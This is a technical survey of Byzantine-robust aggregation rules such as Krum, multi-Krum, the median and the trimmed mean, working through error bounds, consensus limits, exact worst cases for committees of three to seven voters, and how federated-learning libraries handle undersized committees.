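Let n − f voters submit 0 and f voters submit 1. The voters at 0 may be the honest ones. Their variance would then be zero, so a rule with finite κ* must return 0. But the Byzantine voters may instead be f of those at 0. In that case n − 2f honest voters submitted 0 and f submitted 1, so

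$$\bar x_S=\frac{f}{n-f},\qquad v_S=\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2} .$$

The squared error, f²/(n − f)², is f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

In this bad case, the Byzantine voters submit nothing unusual. They vote with the majority, and the rule ignores the f honest voters who disagree. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) objects on ethical grounds that removing outliers in tasks such as content moderation can mean ignoring the views of a minority.

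A committee that must return one of its own texts often has a larger unavoidable error. The following bound is a short derivation that is not in the papers cited here. For even n, let half the voters submit 0 and half submit 1. A selection rule must return one of these values, say 0. If all f Byzantine voters are among those at 0, then n/2 − f honest voters submitted 0 and n/2 submitted 1, and the squared error is n/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. For odd n, the nearly even split used above against Krum works against every selection rule. Every selection rule therefore has

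$$\kappa^*\;\ge\;\frac{n}{n-2f}\ \text{ for even } n,\qquad \frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}\ \text{ for odd } n .$$

| Voters (n) | Fault bound (f) | Lowest possible κ*, any rule | Same limit as an error, in honest standard deviations | Lower bound on κ*, selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
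| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 3 |

When one voter in a committee of three is corrupt, adding a fourth voter halves the lower bound for rules in general. For selection rules it doubles the bound, because four voters can split evenly. When the outputs are single numbers and n is odd, the median achieves the selection bound.

### How honest disagreement lowers the limit

The universal bound limits the error only relative to the variance among honest voters. When the committee trains a model, disagreement among honest voters can also reduce the share of Byzantine voters that any method can tolerate.

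Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, consider honest voters who compute exact gradients g_i on their own data. Writing ḡ for the mean of the honest gradients, they assume that at every setting of the model's parameters

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\|\bar g\|^2 .$$

G² covers the disagreement that remains where the mean gradient is zero, and B² covers the disagreement that grows with the mean gradient. Earlier analyses assumed B = 0, which fails even when fitting a line by least squares. Suppose half the honest voters have data that pull a parameter θ towards zero, with gradient θ, and the other half have data that don't depend on θ, with gradient 0. The mean gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, so no fixed G² can cover the variance for all θ, but B² = 1 does.

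They prove that no training method can guarantee any finite limit on its error over all problems that satisfy this assumption, with G above zero, unless

$$\frac fn\;<\;\frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

With B² = 1, the Byzantine share must be below one third instead of one half. A committee of five then tolerates one Byzantine voter instead of two, and a committee of seven tolerates two instead of three.

The universal bound on κ* explains this formula. When G = 0, the honest variance can be as large as B²‖ḡ‖², so the aggregated gradient can differ from ḡ by √κ*·B·‖ḡ‖. If κ*B² is 1 or more, that error can be as large as ḡ itself, and the aggregate may be zero, in which case training stops making progress. Even the best rule has κ* = f/(n − 2f), so it rules out this failure only if B²f/(n − 2f) < 1, which is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

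The proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* uses loss functions. One group of f voters has a loss minimized at a point z, and another group of f has an equally steep loss minimized at 0. The remaining n − 2f voters are honest and weakly prefer 0. Either group of f may be Byzantine. If the group at 0 is Byzantine, the honest optimum lies towards z, and otherwise it is 0. When the Byzantine share reaches the limit, the assumption allows the loss of the remaining n − 2f voters to become arbitrarily flat while z moves arbitrarily far from 0. Those voters are then almost indifferent, so the problem resembles the one with two equal groups.

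Below the limit, disagreement still costs accuracy. Allouah and colleagues prove that the honest voters' average loss can exceed its minimum by at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f},$$

where μ is a lower limit on the curvature of that average loss. For seven voters and two faults, the second factor is 0.67 with B = 0 and 2 with B² = 1, so the unavoidable loss triples. Shi et al. (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, later proved lower bounds for training with noisy gradients, together with methods that match them up to logarithmic factors.

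The lower limit on f/n applies only to training. A committee that makes a single estimate can still tolerate any Byzantine minority.

Checking that every voter computed its gradient correctly may not help the collector avoid these limits. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues study training in which each user has a personal model and all users share a global one, and they assume convex losses. They show that if a voter can steer the global model to some target by sending false gradients that converge, it can get arbitrarily close to the same target by computing its gradients correctly on false data.

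### Agreement without a trusted collector

Without a trusted collector, each voter sends its output to the others and computes the result itself. All honest voters must obtain the same result, and if they all start with the same value, the result must be that value. A Byzantine voter can send different outputs to different voters, which was impossible when one collector received everything.

If the voters don't sign their messages, they need n ≥ 3f + 1. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) takes this condition from earlier work on single numbers. Comparing three cases with voters A, B and C shows why three voters cannot tolerate one fault.

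1. A and B are honest and both start with 0. They must return 0, whatever C sends.
2. B and C are honest and both start with 1. They must return 1, whatever A sends.
3. A is honest and starts with 0, C is honest and starts with 1, and B is Byzantine. B treats A as an honest voter with value 0 would, and treats C as an honest voter with value 1 would.

In case 3, A may receive exactly the messages it would receive in case 1, so it returns 0. C may receive exactly the messages it would receive in case 2, so it returns 1, and the two honest voters disagree. To make the messages match, a Byzantine voter can run copies of the honest program on invented inputs and send what those copies would send.

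The same limit applies to larger committees. If a protocol tolerated f faults among 3f voters, three voters could each run f of its participants and tolerate one fault among the three, which is impossible.

This argument fails if voters sign their messages, because B can no longer invent messages from C. If the messages also arrive on time, all honest voters can obtain the same list of submissions, and n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough again.

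Without signatures, 3f + 1 voters can also obtain a common list if messages arrive on time. Each honest voter then applies the same deterministic rule to it. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to extend its results to committees without a collector. Without a collector or signatures, a rule that needs 2f + 1 voters with a collector therefore needs four voters for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. Krum, with its original requirement of 2f + 3, needs five, seven and ten. Three voters tolerate no faults in this setting.

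### Agreement inside the honest region

For vectors, the result may also need to lie in the convex hull of the honest outputs, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and the line segment between any two of its points. For numbers, the hull is the honest range. For three points in a plane, it is a triangle unless they lie on one line.

Agreeing on each component separately can produce a result outside the convex hull of the honest voters' vectors, just as the coordinate-wise median can return a vector that resembles no submission. In an example from Vaidya and Garg, the honest voters all submit probability vectors, but the components of the result add up to only 1/2. Every point in the convex hull of probability vectors is also a probability vector, so this result lies outside the hull.

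Vaidya and Garg prove that exact agreement on a point in the honest hull requires

$$n\;\ge\;\max\big(3f+1,\;(d+1)f+1\big)$$

when messages arrive on time, where d is the number of components, and that this many voters are enough. The second term comes from geometry. Suppose three voters submit the corners of a triangle and one may be Byzantine. Whichever corner is false, the result must lie on the side between the other two. No point lies on all three sides, so no result is safe. In d dimensions, the same argument uses d + 1 points that don't all lie in one (d − 1)-dimensional plane.

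With one more voter, a safe point exists. Four points in a plane either form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, or one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three. The crossing point, or the point in the triangle, stays in the hull of the remaining points when any one point is removed. For the general case, Vaidya and Garg use Tverberg's theorem, by which any (d + 1)f + 1 points can be split into f + 1 groups whose hulls share a point. Removing f points leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point is in the hull of any n − f outputs, including the honest ones.

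If messages can take arbitrarily long, exact agreement is impossible even if the only fault is that one voter stops. Honest voters can then only bring their results within a chosen distance of each other. Vaidya and Garg prove that this requires n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1, a bound that Mendes and Herlihy also published in 2013. The additional f voters are needed because a voter cannot wait for outputs that may never arrive, and f of those that do arrive may still be Byzantine.

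| Components (d) | Voters for f = 1, messages on time, exact agreement | Voters for f = 1, unlimited delays, approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,003 |

The triangle argument involves no messages, so the (d + 1)f + 1 requirement applies even with a trusted collector. A small committee whose outputs are embeddings of 1,000 components cannot meet it. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean still have a finite κ*, because a finite κ* ensures only that the result is near the honest mean, not that it lies in the honest hull.

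### Why Krum is hard to replicate

In a committee without a collector, each voter could repeatedly run Krum on whatever it receives instead of agreeing on a common list, but the voters' results may never converge. Suppose two honest voters hold 0, two hold 1, and a fifth, Byzantine voter sends 0 to the first pair and 1 to the second. With f = 1, Krum scores each output on its two nearest neighbours, so the three identical values that each pair sees score zero and win. Every honest voter keeps its value, and the same thing can happen in every later round. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proves that a related method, in which each voter takes the geometric median of a smallest-diameter subset, also fails to converge. It adds that methods based on medoids, such as Krum, would fail for a similar reason.

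*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives three reasons why multi-Krum is hard to replicate. One is that each score depends on all the other outputs, so a voter cannot update its selection incrementally as outputs arrive. In an example with six 200-component vectors and f = 1, running multi-Krum on all six selects a different set of three than running it on the first five and then making a second selection that includes the sixth.

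Gillespie's second reason is that the selection is discontinuous. Suppose that three of six voters submit 0, three submit 10, and f = 1. Published Krum gives every output a score of 100. If one of the zeros becomes 0.001, the values at 10 have the lowest score, about 99.98, and Krum returns 10. If one of the tens becomes 9.999 instead, Krum returns 0. Two voters whose computers round differently can therefore get completely different results near a tie. For multi-Krum the jump is Δ/m, where Δ is the distance between the output that leaves the selection and the one that replaces it. This jump doesn't shrink with the rounding error, so voters cannot solve the problem by accepting small differences.

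Like Krum, any selection rule for vectors with at least two components is discontinuous unless it always returns the same voter's output. Any arrangement of n distinct points can move smoothly into any other without two points ever meeting. A continuous rule cannot switch voters along the way, because its output would jump from one point to another. It therefore selects the same voter in every arrangement, and that voter may be Byzantine. This argument fails for single numbers, which cannot pass each other without meeting, and the median of an odd number of values is a continuous selection rule. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are continuous for vectors too, but they are blending rules.

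The third reason is that a Byzantine voter may send different outputs to different voters. Honest voters then filter different lists, so their results can differ even though they all ran a robust rule.

In Gillespie's remedy, voters sign their outputs and circulate them until everyone holds the same set. If a voter signs two conflicting outputs for the same round, the signatures prove misconduct and the others permanently exclude that voter. Each voter then runs multi-Krum in exact integer arithmetic and breaks ties by a fingerprint of the content. In all tests of a prototype with ten voters, three of them Byzantine, the honest voters obtained identical results. The remedy doesn't overcome the impossibility of exact agreement under unlimited delays, because an attacker who controls delivery can postpone convergence indefinitely, and a proof of misconduct that arrives late can change a result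 already computed. It also guarantees only consistency, so accuracy still depends on Krum, with at least 2f + 3 accepted outputs.

### An unbounded ratio alongside a finite κ*

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms* proves that Krum's approximation ratio to the geometric median is unbounded, even with a trusted collector. This theorem seems to contradict the proofs for Krum.

Cambus and colleagues measure error by an approximation ratio. They take the geometric median of every set of n − f outputs, since any of these sets may be the honest one, and find the smallest ball that contains all these medians. The ratio is the distance from the result to the geometric median of the honest outputs, divided by the ball's radius.

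In the proof, the Byzantine voters send nothing. Only n − f outputs arrive, so there is only one candidate median and the radius is zero. Krum returns a submitted output, which generally isn't the geometric median. Its error is then positive, so the ratio of error to radius is infinite.

For example, if three of four voters submit the corners of an equilateral triangle and the fourth stays silent, the geometric median and the mean are both at the centre. Krum returns a corner, so its approximation ratio is infinite. But each corner's squared distance from the mean equals the honest variance, so the fraction used for κ* is 1.

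The results are consistent because κ* divides the error by how much the honest outputs differ, while the approximation ratio divides it by how uncertain the collector is about the honest median. When the Byzantine voters stay silent, that uncertainty disappears but the honest outputs still differ.

Little in the theorem is specific to Krum. Every selection rule fails in the triangle example, since no voter submitted the centre. Even a rule that returned the exact honest mean would have an unbounded ratio, because the mean and the geometric median usually differ. The result also holds for multi-Krum, which averages several outputs, because that average usually isn't the geometric median either. Cambus and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they wrongly argue that multi-Krum returns the same output as Krum when only n − f outputs arrive. It still averages several outputs in that case.

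### Lower bounds on approximating the mean

*Centroid Approximation* applies the same kind of ratio to the mean. The candidates are the means of all sets of n − f outputs, and the error is the distance to the honest mean. Cambus and colleagues report that the ratio is at least 2 for any rule that returns the honest voters' common value whenever they agree exactly. These rules include every rule with finite κ*.

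The example behind the universal bound also proves this one. When n − f voters submit 0 and f submit 1, the rule must return 0. The candidate means run from 0 to f/(n − f), so the smallest ball containing them has radius f/(2(n − f)). If the honest mean is f/(n − f), the output's error is exactly twice that radius, giving a ratio of 2. Unlike the universal bound on κ*, this limit doesn't improve as more honest voters join. The smallest-diameter rule attains this limit with a trusted collector.

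Rules that must keep every component within the honest range, such as the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, have a different lower bound:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\min\left\{\left\lfloor\tfrac{n-f}{f}\right\rfloor,\;d\right\}} .$$

For five voters, one fault and at least four components, this bound is 1.41. The proof uses an example in which each of four honest voters submits a 1 in a different component and zeros elsewhere, while the Byzantine voter submits only zeros. Each component has at most one 1, which could have come from the Byzantine voter, so the rule must return the zero vector. The honest mean is 1/4 in each of those four components, so its distance from the zero vector is 0.5. Cambus and colleagues divide this distance by the largest distance between two candidate means, 0.354. Dividing instead by the actual radius of the ball, 0.217, gives a ratio of 2.31.

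In this example the squared error is one third of the honest variance, which is the lowest κ* possible for five voters and one fault. If more honest voters join, each with a 1 in a new component, that fraction falls as 1/(n − 2), while the approximation ratio grows roughly as √n. The two measures therefore rank the rules differently. The trimmed mean is optimal by κ*, but the smallest-diameter rule has the better worst-case approximation ratio.

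## Exact calculations for committees of three to seven voters

General bounds are of little use for very small committees, where Krum's upper and lower bounds on κ* are far apart. But each score in such a committee contains only a few distances, so the worst case can often be calculated by hand. The figures below are calculated from the rules' definitions unless a source is named. "Ratio" means the fraction in the definition of κ*, the squared error divided by the variance of the honest outputs. When outputs tie, the worst case assumes that the tie-break favours the Byzantine voters, who may have the smallest identifiers.

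### Three voters

With three voters and f = 1, Krum as published has no neighbours to count, so a Byzantine voter with the smallest identifier controls the result in every round.

Modified Krum counts one neighbour, so an output's score is its squared distance to the nearest other output. The two closest outputs always tie for the lowest score, and the tie-break determines which one is returned. Suppose the honest voters submit 0 and 1 and the Byzantine voter submits −0.99. The closest pair is then −0.99 and 0, and the rule returns −0.99 if the Byzantine voter has the smaller identifier. The squared distance from −0.99 to the honest mean of 0.5 is 8.9 times the honest variance of 0.25. This ratio approaches 9 as the Byzantine value approaches −1. It can't exceed 9, because a Byzantine output wins only if it is at least as close to one honest output as the honest outputs are to each other.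 Breaking the tie at random would reduce the average ratio to about 5.

Multi-Krum with m = 2 averages the closest pair, and its ratio in this example approaches 4, its worst case. The median returns 0, with a ratio of 1, which is its worst case. By the universal bound, no rule has a lower worst case for three voters.

Texts have no middle value, because their embedding vectors have no natural order. For three texts, the medoid with plain distances is a better choice than Krum. It returns the output opposite the longest side of the triangle formed by the three outputs. It can only return a Byzantine output that is no farther from either honest output than the honest outputs are from each other, which limits the ratio to 3. No selection rule can do better for vectors with two or more components, because if the outputs form an equilateral triangle, any rule has to return one corner, and the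 ratio is 3 if that corner is Byzantine.

### Middle-value selection in control systems

The median of three is much older than Krum. Flight-control engineers use it under the name middle-value (or mid-value) selection. Three sensors measure the same quantity, such as an aircraft's pitch rate, and the selector passes on the middle reading.

If one sensor fails, the selected reading still lies between the two healthy ones, whether the failed sensor sticks at zero, jumps to its maximum or drifts slowly. The selector works without identifying the failed sensor or using a disagreement threshold. Its output also changes continuously, which matters when the reading controls a moving surface, whereas modified Krum can jump from one healthy reading to the other when the closest pair changes.

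The method needs a third reading. Once the system disconnects a failed sensor, the remaining two have no middle value, and if they disagree, the selector must use other information to decide which is right.

### Four voters

With four voters and f = 1, Krum as published scores each output by its distance to its nearest neighbour, so the winner again comes from the closest pair. A Byzantine voter can copy any honest output, which gives both the copy and the original a score of zero. If the honest outputs all differ, the Byzantine voter can therefore choose which of them the committee returns.

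Some attacks are worse than copying. If the honest voters submit 0, 1 and 2 and the Byzantine voter submits 2.99, the closest pair is 2 and 2.99, and the tie-break may choose 2.99. The ratio approaches 6 as the Byzantine value approaches 3, and no arrangement of single numbers gives a higher ratio. For vectors, the worst case is 7.46, with the honest outputs at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

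Modified Krum counts two neighbours. On the number line, a Byzantine value outside the honest range can no longer win, because the honest value next to it always has a lower score. A Byzantine voter can still make the rule choose a bad output by copying an honest value. If the honest voters submit 0, 0.01 and 1 and the Byzantine voter copies 1, each copy of 1 scores 0.9801 and the value 0.01 scores 0.9802, so the rule returns 1. The ratio is almost 2. This is the worst case for numbers, and it equals the lower bound for every selection rule with four voters.

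For four numbers, the median is the same rule as the trimmed mean with f = 1, and its worst ratio is 0.5. The documentation of ByzFL, a Python library for Byzantine-resilient training, includes an example with four voters. The honest voters submit (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and the Byzantine voter submits the honest mean with its sign reversed. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), a ratio of 0.375. Modified Krum would return (4, 5, 6), which is the honest mean. Krum can therefore be more accurate on particular outputs, although the trimmed mean has the better worst case.

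The copying attack is strongest in the smallest committees. When a score counts at most f neighbours, an honest output and its f copies all score zero. This happens with up to 2f + 2 voters under published Krum and up to 2f + 1 under modified Krum. The attack is harder in larger committees but still possible.

### Five voters

With five voters and one fault, published Krum scores each submission using its two nearest neighbours. Suppose the honest voters submit 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the Byzantine voter submits 3.01.

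| Submitted value | Voter | Two nearest other values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | honest | 1, 2 | 5 |
| 1 | honest | 0, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | honest | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | honest | 3.01, 2 | **1.0001** |
| 3.01 | Byzantine | 3, 2 | 1.0202 |

Krum returns 3, the most extreme honest value, with a ratio of 1.8, because the Byzantine voter has submitted a value very close to it. The median and modified Krum both return 2, with a ratio of 0.2.

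Both versions of Krum have worse cases. For published Krum, let the honest voters submit −0.01, 0, 1 and 2, and let the Byzantine voter also submit 2. Krum returns 2, and the ratio approaches 25/11 ≈ 2.27 as −0.01 approaches 0. For modified Krum, let the honest voters submit −1.01, 0, 0 and 1, and let the Byzantine voter submit 1.01. The rule returns 1, and the ratio approaches 2 as −1.01 and 1.01 approach −1 and 1. Checking which of the five sorted values each rule can return shows that these are the worst cases when votes are single numbers.

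The median's worst ratio is 1, but the median can't be used on texts. If five texts are all equally far apart, any selection rule may return a Byzantine one, which gives a ratio of 5/3. So no selection rule for vectors with at least four components has a κ* below 5/3 (about 1.67). For five texts, Krum may therefore be closer to the best possible rule than its comparison with the median suggests.

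Multi-Krum with m = 4 drops one output and averages the rest. If it drops an honest output x and keeps the Byzantine output b, its error is one quarter of the distance between x and b. Let M be the mean of the other three honest outputs and A the distance from x to M. In the worst case, the scores of x and b are both computed from their distances to these three outputs. Multi-Krum keeps b only if its score is no higher than that of x, so b is at most A from M and at most 2A from x. The error is therefore at most A/2. The honest variance is at least 3A²/16 because x is A from M, so the ratio of squared error to honest variance is at most 4/3. If x is instead one of the neighbours used to compute b's score, a similar comparison gives a ratio of at most 1.

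This equals the lower bound of Bareilles and colleagues, so κ* is exactly 4/3 for vectors of any length. Modified Krum's κ* is at least 2, so averaging improves the worst case for five voters with one fault. The general bounds were not tight enough to show this. The same argument gives 4/(n − 2) for every committee of three to six voters with one fault and m = n − 1.

With five voters and two faults, two identical Byzantine outputs defeat published Krum, as in the earlier example at 1,000. Modified Krum's worst case is −0.01, 0, 1, 2 and 2, the same list as published Krum's worst case with one fault. If both copies of 2 are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0.33 and the ratio approaches 12.5.

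Multi-Krum with m = 3 also does badly in this case. If the honest voters submit −1, 0 and 1 and both Byzantine voters submit 3.23, each Byzantine value scores 4.97, while the honest values −1 and 1 score 5. The rule drops those two honest values and returns 2.15, although the honest mean is 0.

The table gives κ* for single numbers, with m = n − f for multi-Krum.

| Voters (n) | Fault bound (f) | Published Krum | Modified Krum | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
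|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | infinite | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.27 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | infinite | 12.5 | at least 6.98 | 2 | 2 |

Going from three to four voters with one fault helps modified Krum far more than going from four to five.

### Six and seven voters

A committee of six tolerates no more Byzantine voters than a committee of five, but the sixth voter can greatly reduce the damage they do. With six voters, unlike with five, published Krum has bounded error against two Byzantine voters, although they can still give any honest output a score of zero by both copying it.

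With seven voters and two faults, published Krum counts three neighbours, and copying can still succeed. In the running example, the earlier attack that made 10.6 win with two copies has a ratio of 2.5. The two corrupt voters can make any of the five honest values win by copying it, because even the most isolated one, 10.6, is only 0.3 from its nearest honest neighbour. A more isolated value would lose even with two copies. For example, if four honest voters submitted values close to 10.0 and the fifth submitted 20, each copy of 20 would score about 100, while the other four values would score almost zero.

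Modified Krum counts four neighbours and resists this attack slightly better. The values 10.3 and 10.6 both score exactly 0.2925, so the output depends on the tie-break rule. In a program, it may depend on rounding errors instead, because a computer cannot store most of these decimals exactly. The median returns 10.3 and the trimmed mean returns 10.35.

The attackers can also make published Krum return a value outside the honest range, for example by submitting 9.7 and 9.49. They cannot do this with the median or the trimmed mean.

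| Submitted value | Voter | Three nearest other values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.49 | Byzantine | 9.7, 9.8, 10.0 | 0.4003 |
| 9.7 | Byzantine | 9.8, 9.49, 10.0 | **0.1441** |
| 9.8 | honest | 9.7, 10.0, 9.49 | 0.1461 |
| 10.0 | honest | 10.15, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.1525 |
| 10.15 | honest | 10.0, 10.3, 9.8 | 0.1675 |
| 10.3 | honest | 10.15, 10.0, 10.6 | 0.2025 |
| 10.6 | honest | 10.3, 10.15, 10.0 | 0.6525 |

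The rule selects 9.7, which is below the lowest honest value, 9.8. The output at 9.49 is a decoy that gives 9.7 a near neighbour below it. The ratio is 3.0, so this attack does more damage than copying 10.6.

### Answers that either match or do not

Some outputs have no useful notion of closeness. Two multiple-choice answers either match or they don't, so the distance between them is 0 or 1. An output in a group of k matching answers has k − 1 neighbours at distance 0, and each remaining neighbour adds 1 to its score. Published Krum therefore gives it a score of

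$$\max(0,\;n-f-1-k) .$$

If no group has n − f − 1 members, the largest group wins. A group that reaches that size scores zero. Two groups can both reach it only if 2(n − f − 1) ≤ n, which means n ≤ 2f + 2. With 2f + 3 voters or more, at most one group can score zero, so Krum gives the same result as a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins. With exactly 2f + 2 voters, two groups both score zero if each has half the committee, but a plurality vote also ties in that case.

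Below that size the two rules differ. Suppose three honest voters answer "B" and two Byzantine voters answer "C". A plurality vote returns "B". Published Krum with f = 2 counts only one neighbour, so every output has a matching neighbour and scores zero. The tie-break may then choose "C", even though the honest voters all agree and form a majority. Modified Krum avoids this because a group scores zero only if it has at least n − f members, and two groups cannot both be that large when n ≥ 2f + 1.

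Farhadkhani and colleagues check aggregation rules against the case in which all honest voters submit the same output. A rule that meets their definition must return that output. It then acts like a majority vote, which they describe as optimal when there is no uncertainty about the correct response.

Like Krum, a plurality vote can choose a Byzantine answer when honest voters disagree. If five honest voters give five different answers and two Byzantine voters agree on a sixth, the sixth wins by two votes to one. To prevent this, some honest answer must have more than f supporters. If the n − f honest voters give at most r different answers, n ≥ (r + 1)f + 1 guarantees this. Seven voters with two faults are therefore safe if the honest voters give at most two different answers, and five voters with one fault are safe with up to three.

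A strict majority vote returns an answer only if more than half the committee gave it. If fewer than half the voters are Byzantine (f < n/2), they cannot pass an answer that no honest voter gave. The vote returns nothing when no answer has a majority, but it may still be better than Krum, which always returns an answer, if the committee can ask again or refer the question to a person.

Krum is more useful when answers can be similar without being identical. If three honest voters say the same thing in different words, an exact comparison counts three different answers, but an embedding model should place them close together, which gives them low Krum scores.

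### Setting f too high or too low

The value entered for f can differ from b, the number of voters who are actually Byzantine. Published Krum scores each output by ignoring the f + 1 outputs farthest from it, so a larger f makes each score depend on fewer neighbours.

If f is too high, each score counts so few neighbours that those counted for a Byzantine output can all be identical to it. This happens when f ≥ n − b − 1, and b identical Byzantine outputs then win however far they are from the honest outputs, provided the honest outputs all differ. With two Byzantine voters, the failure starts at f = 4 in a committee of seven. In a committee of five, it starts at f = 2, the actual number of Byzantine voters.

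If f is too low, the scores of honest outputs must include distances to Byzantine outputs. Including one such distance is harmless as long as honest voters are in the majority. Each honest score then includes the distance to the nearest Byzantine output, but each Byzantine score includes distances to at least two honest outputs, so a distant Byzantine output still scores worse and isn't chosen. Krum has bounded error if b is at most f + 2 and f isn't too high.

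When b is f + 3 or more, the attack on the closest-to-all rule works again. Suppose f = 0 and four honest voters submit 9.8, 10.0, 10.15 and 10.3, while three Byzantine voters submit 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Krum leaves 1,000,000 out of each honest output's score but counts 10,000. The lowest honest score is about 100.8 million and the score of 1,000 is about 84.9 million, so Krum returns 1,000. Setting f = 1 would prevent this.

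The next table applies published Krum to the five honest values from the running example plus one of three pairs of Byzantine values at a time, so b = 2 throughout.

| Entered f | Neighbours | Result with 18.475 and 60 | Result with 1,000 twice | Result with 10.6 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.3 or 10.6 (tie) |
| 2 | 3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
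| 3 | 2 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.0, 10.15 or 10.3 (tie) | 1,000 | 10.6 |

Setting f to one less than the true number of faults works well here because it turns published Krum into modified Krum. In a small committee, a higher f makes copying easier rather than adding a safety margin, and in a committee of five it can remove the protection entirely.

### What software does below the minimum

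Flower, a framework for training models across many devices, continues without warning when a committee is too small. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) sets the number of neighbours to n − f − 2 or 1, whichever is larger, and never checks n against 2f + 3. The single-output version, in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* (2025), calls the same function with m = 1 and adds no check.

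With three voters and f = 1, the formula gives zero neighbours but the program uses one, so it runs modified Krum, which has bounded error. With five voters and f = 2, the formula already gives one neighbour, so the program is as vulnerable to identical corrupt models as the published rule.

Flower sets n to the number of valid replies it receives, so if seven voters take part with f = 2 and two honest ones drop out, it applies the five-voter rule without warning. Blanchard and colleagues instead replace a missing output with a vector of zeros, which keeps n fixed. When honest voters are in the majority, Flower's default of f = 0 bounds the error against up to two Byzantine voters, but not against three.

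Two other details of the code affect small committees. By default, its multi-Krum weights each selected model by the number of training examples the voter reports, rather than equally, so a selected Byzantine voter can claim a huge number and almost determine the result. The error stays bounded if every selected output is near the honest ones, but the benefit of averaging disappears. The code also computes squared distances as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, which loses precision when two models are large and nearly equal. Single-precision numbers just below one million are 0.0625 apart, so when models have squared lengths of about one million, rounding can hide squared distances smaller than 0.0625 and decide which model wins.

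Calicarpa's *Aggregators*, which documents a software library also called Krum, gives minimum committee sizes of 2f + 3 for the Krum rule and 4f + 3 for Bulyan. Each rule has a checking function that returns an error message when the settings are invalid, but the default version of a rule runs this check only in debug mode. An undersized committee can therefore cause an error during development and run without one in production, unless the user calls the version that always checks.

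*FedSecurity* (2023), a component of FedML, another federated-learning library, is for testing attacks and defences. Its Bulyan code, *bulyan_defense.py*, fails at startup if the configured number of clients per round is below 4f + 3. The check is a Python assertion, so Python skips it in optimized mode.

The scoring function in Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* adds up the first n − f − 2 sorted squared distances. With three voters and f = 1, there are no distances to add, so every output scores zero. Unless another part of the program rejects the committee, the choice then depends only on the order of the voters.

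ByzFL's Minimum Diameter Averaging (MDA) defaults to f = 0, which turns off its protection. The only subset of size n − f is then the whole committee, so the rule returns the plain mean, which a single Byzantine voter can control.

The name "Krum" does not reliably identify the rule either. The Krum aggregator in P2PFL, a library for peer-to-peer training, takes no fault bound. According to its documentation, it selects the model with the smallest sum of distances to all the others. If the code uses plain distances, this is the medoid, which withstands any corrupt minority. If it squares them, this is the closest-to-all rule, which two colluding voters can defeat.

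## Training experiments under constructed attacks

Most measurements of these rules come from distributed training, where voters submit gradients or updated models and the collector applies the rule hundreds or thousands of times in a row. The usual benchmark tasks are recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and the much harder task of sorting small colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). Random guessing scores about 10% on either.

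### Early experiments with crude attacks

Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum in 2017 on MNIST and on spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. Honest voters computed each gradient from only three examples. Byzantine voters submitted random noise in some runs and a greatly scaled-up reversed gradient in others. With a third of the voters Byzantine, Krum clearly outperformed averaging. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports that Krum was also unaffected in cases where 45% of the voters submitted Gaussian noise. To meet the 2f + 3 requirement, a committee needs at least nine voters if a third are corrupt, and about 30 if 45% are.

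When no voter was Byzantine, Krum did much worse than averaging. One conference reviewer concluded that nobody would accept such a drop in performance unless they were sure that a third of the machines were corrupt. The reviewer underrated the danger of averaging, since a single malicious voter can control a mean. Another reviewer noted that Blanchard and colleagues measured the drop after 500 rounds. At 100 examples per round, this is 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST's 60,000 images, so the result applies to an early stage of training.

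Krum is slow because it uses only one voter's output per step, whereas multi-Krum averages m of the n outputs. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on the AggregaThor training system, puts multi-Krum's speed at √(m/n) times that of averaging all outputs when no voter is Byzantine. For seven voters and m = 3, this is 65%, while the estimate of m/n by El-Mhamdi and colleagues gives 43%. The two would be compatible if the first compares the noise per step and the second compares the number of steps needed, because averaging m outputs reduces the noise by a factor of √m.

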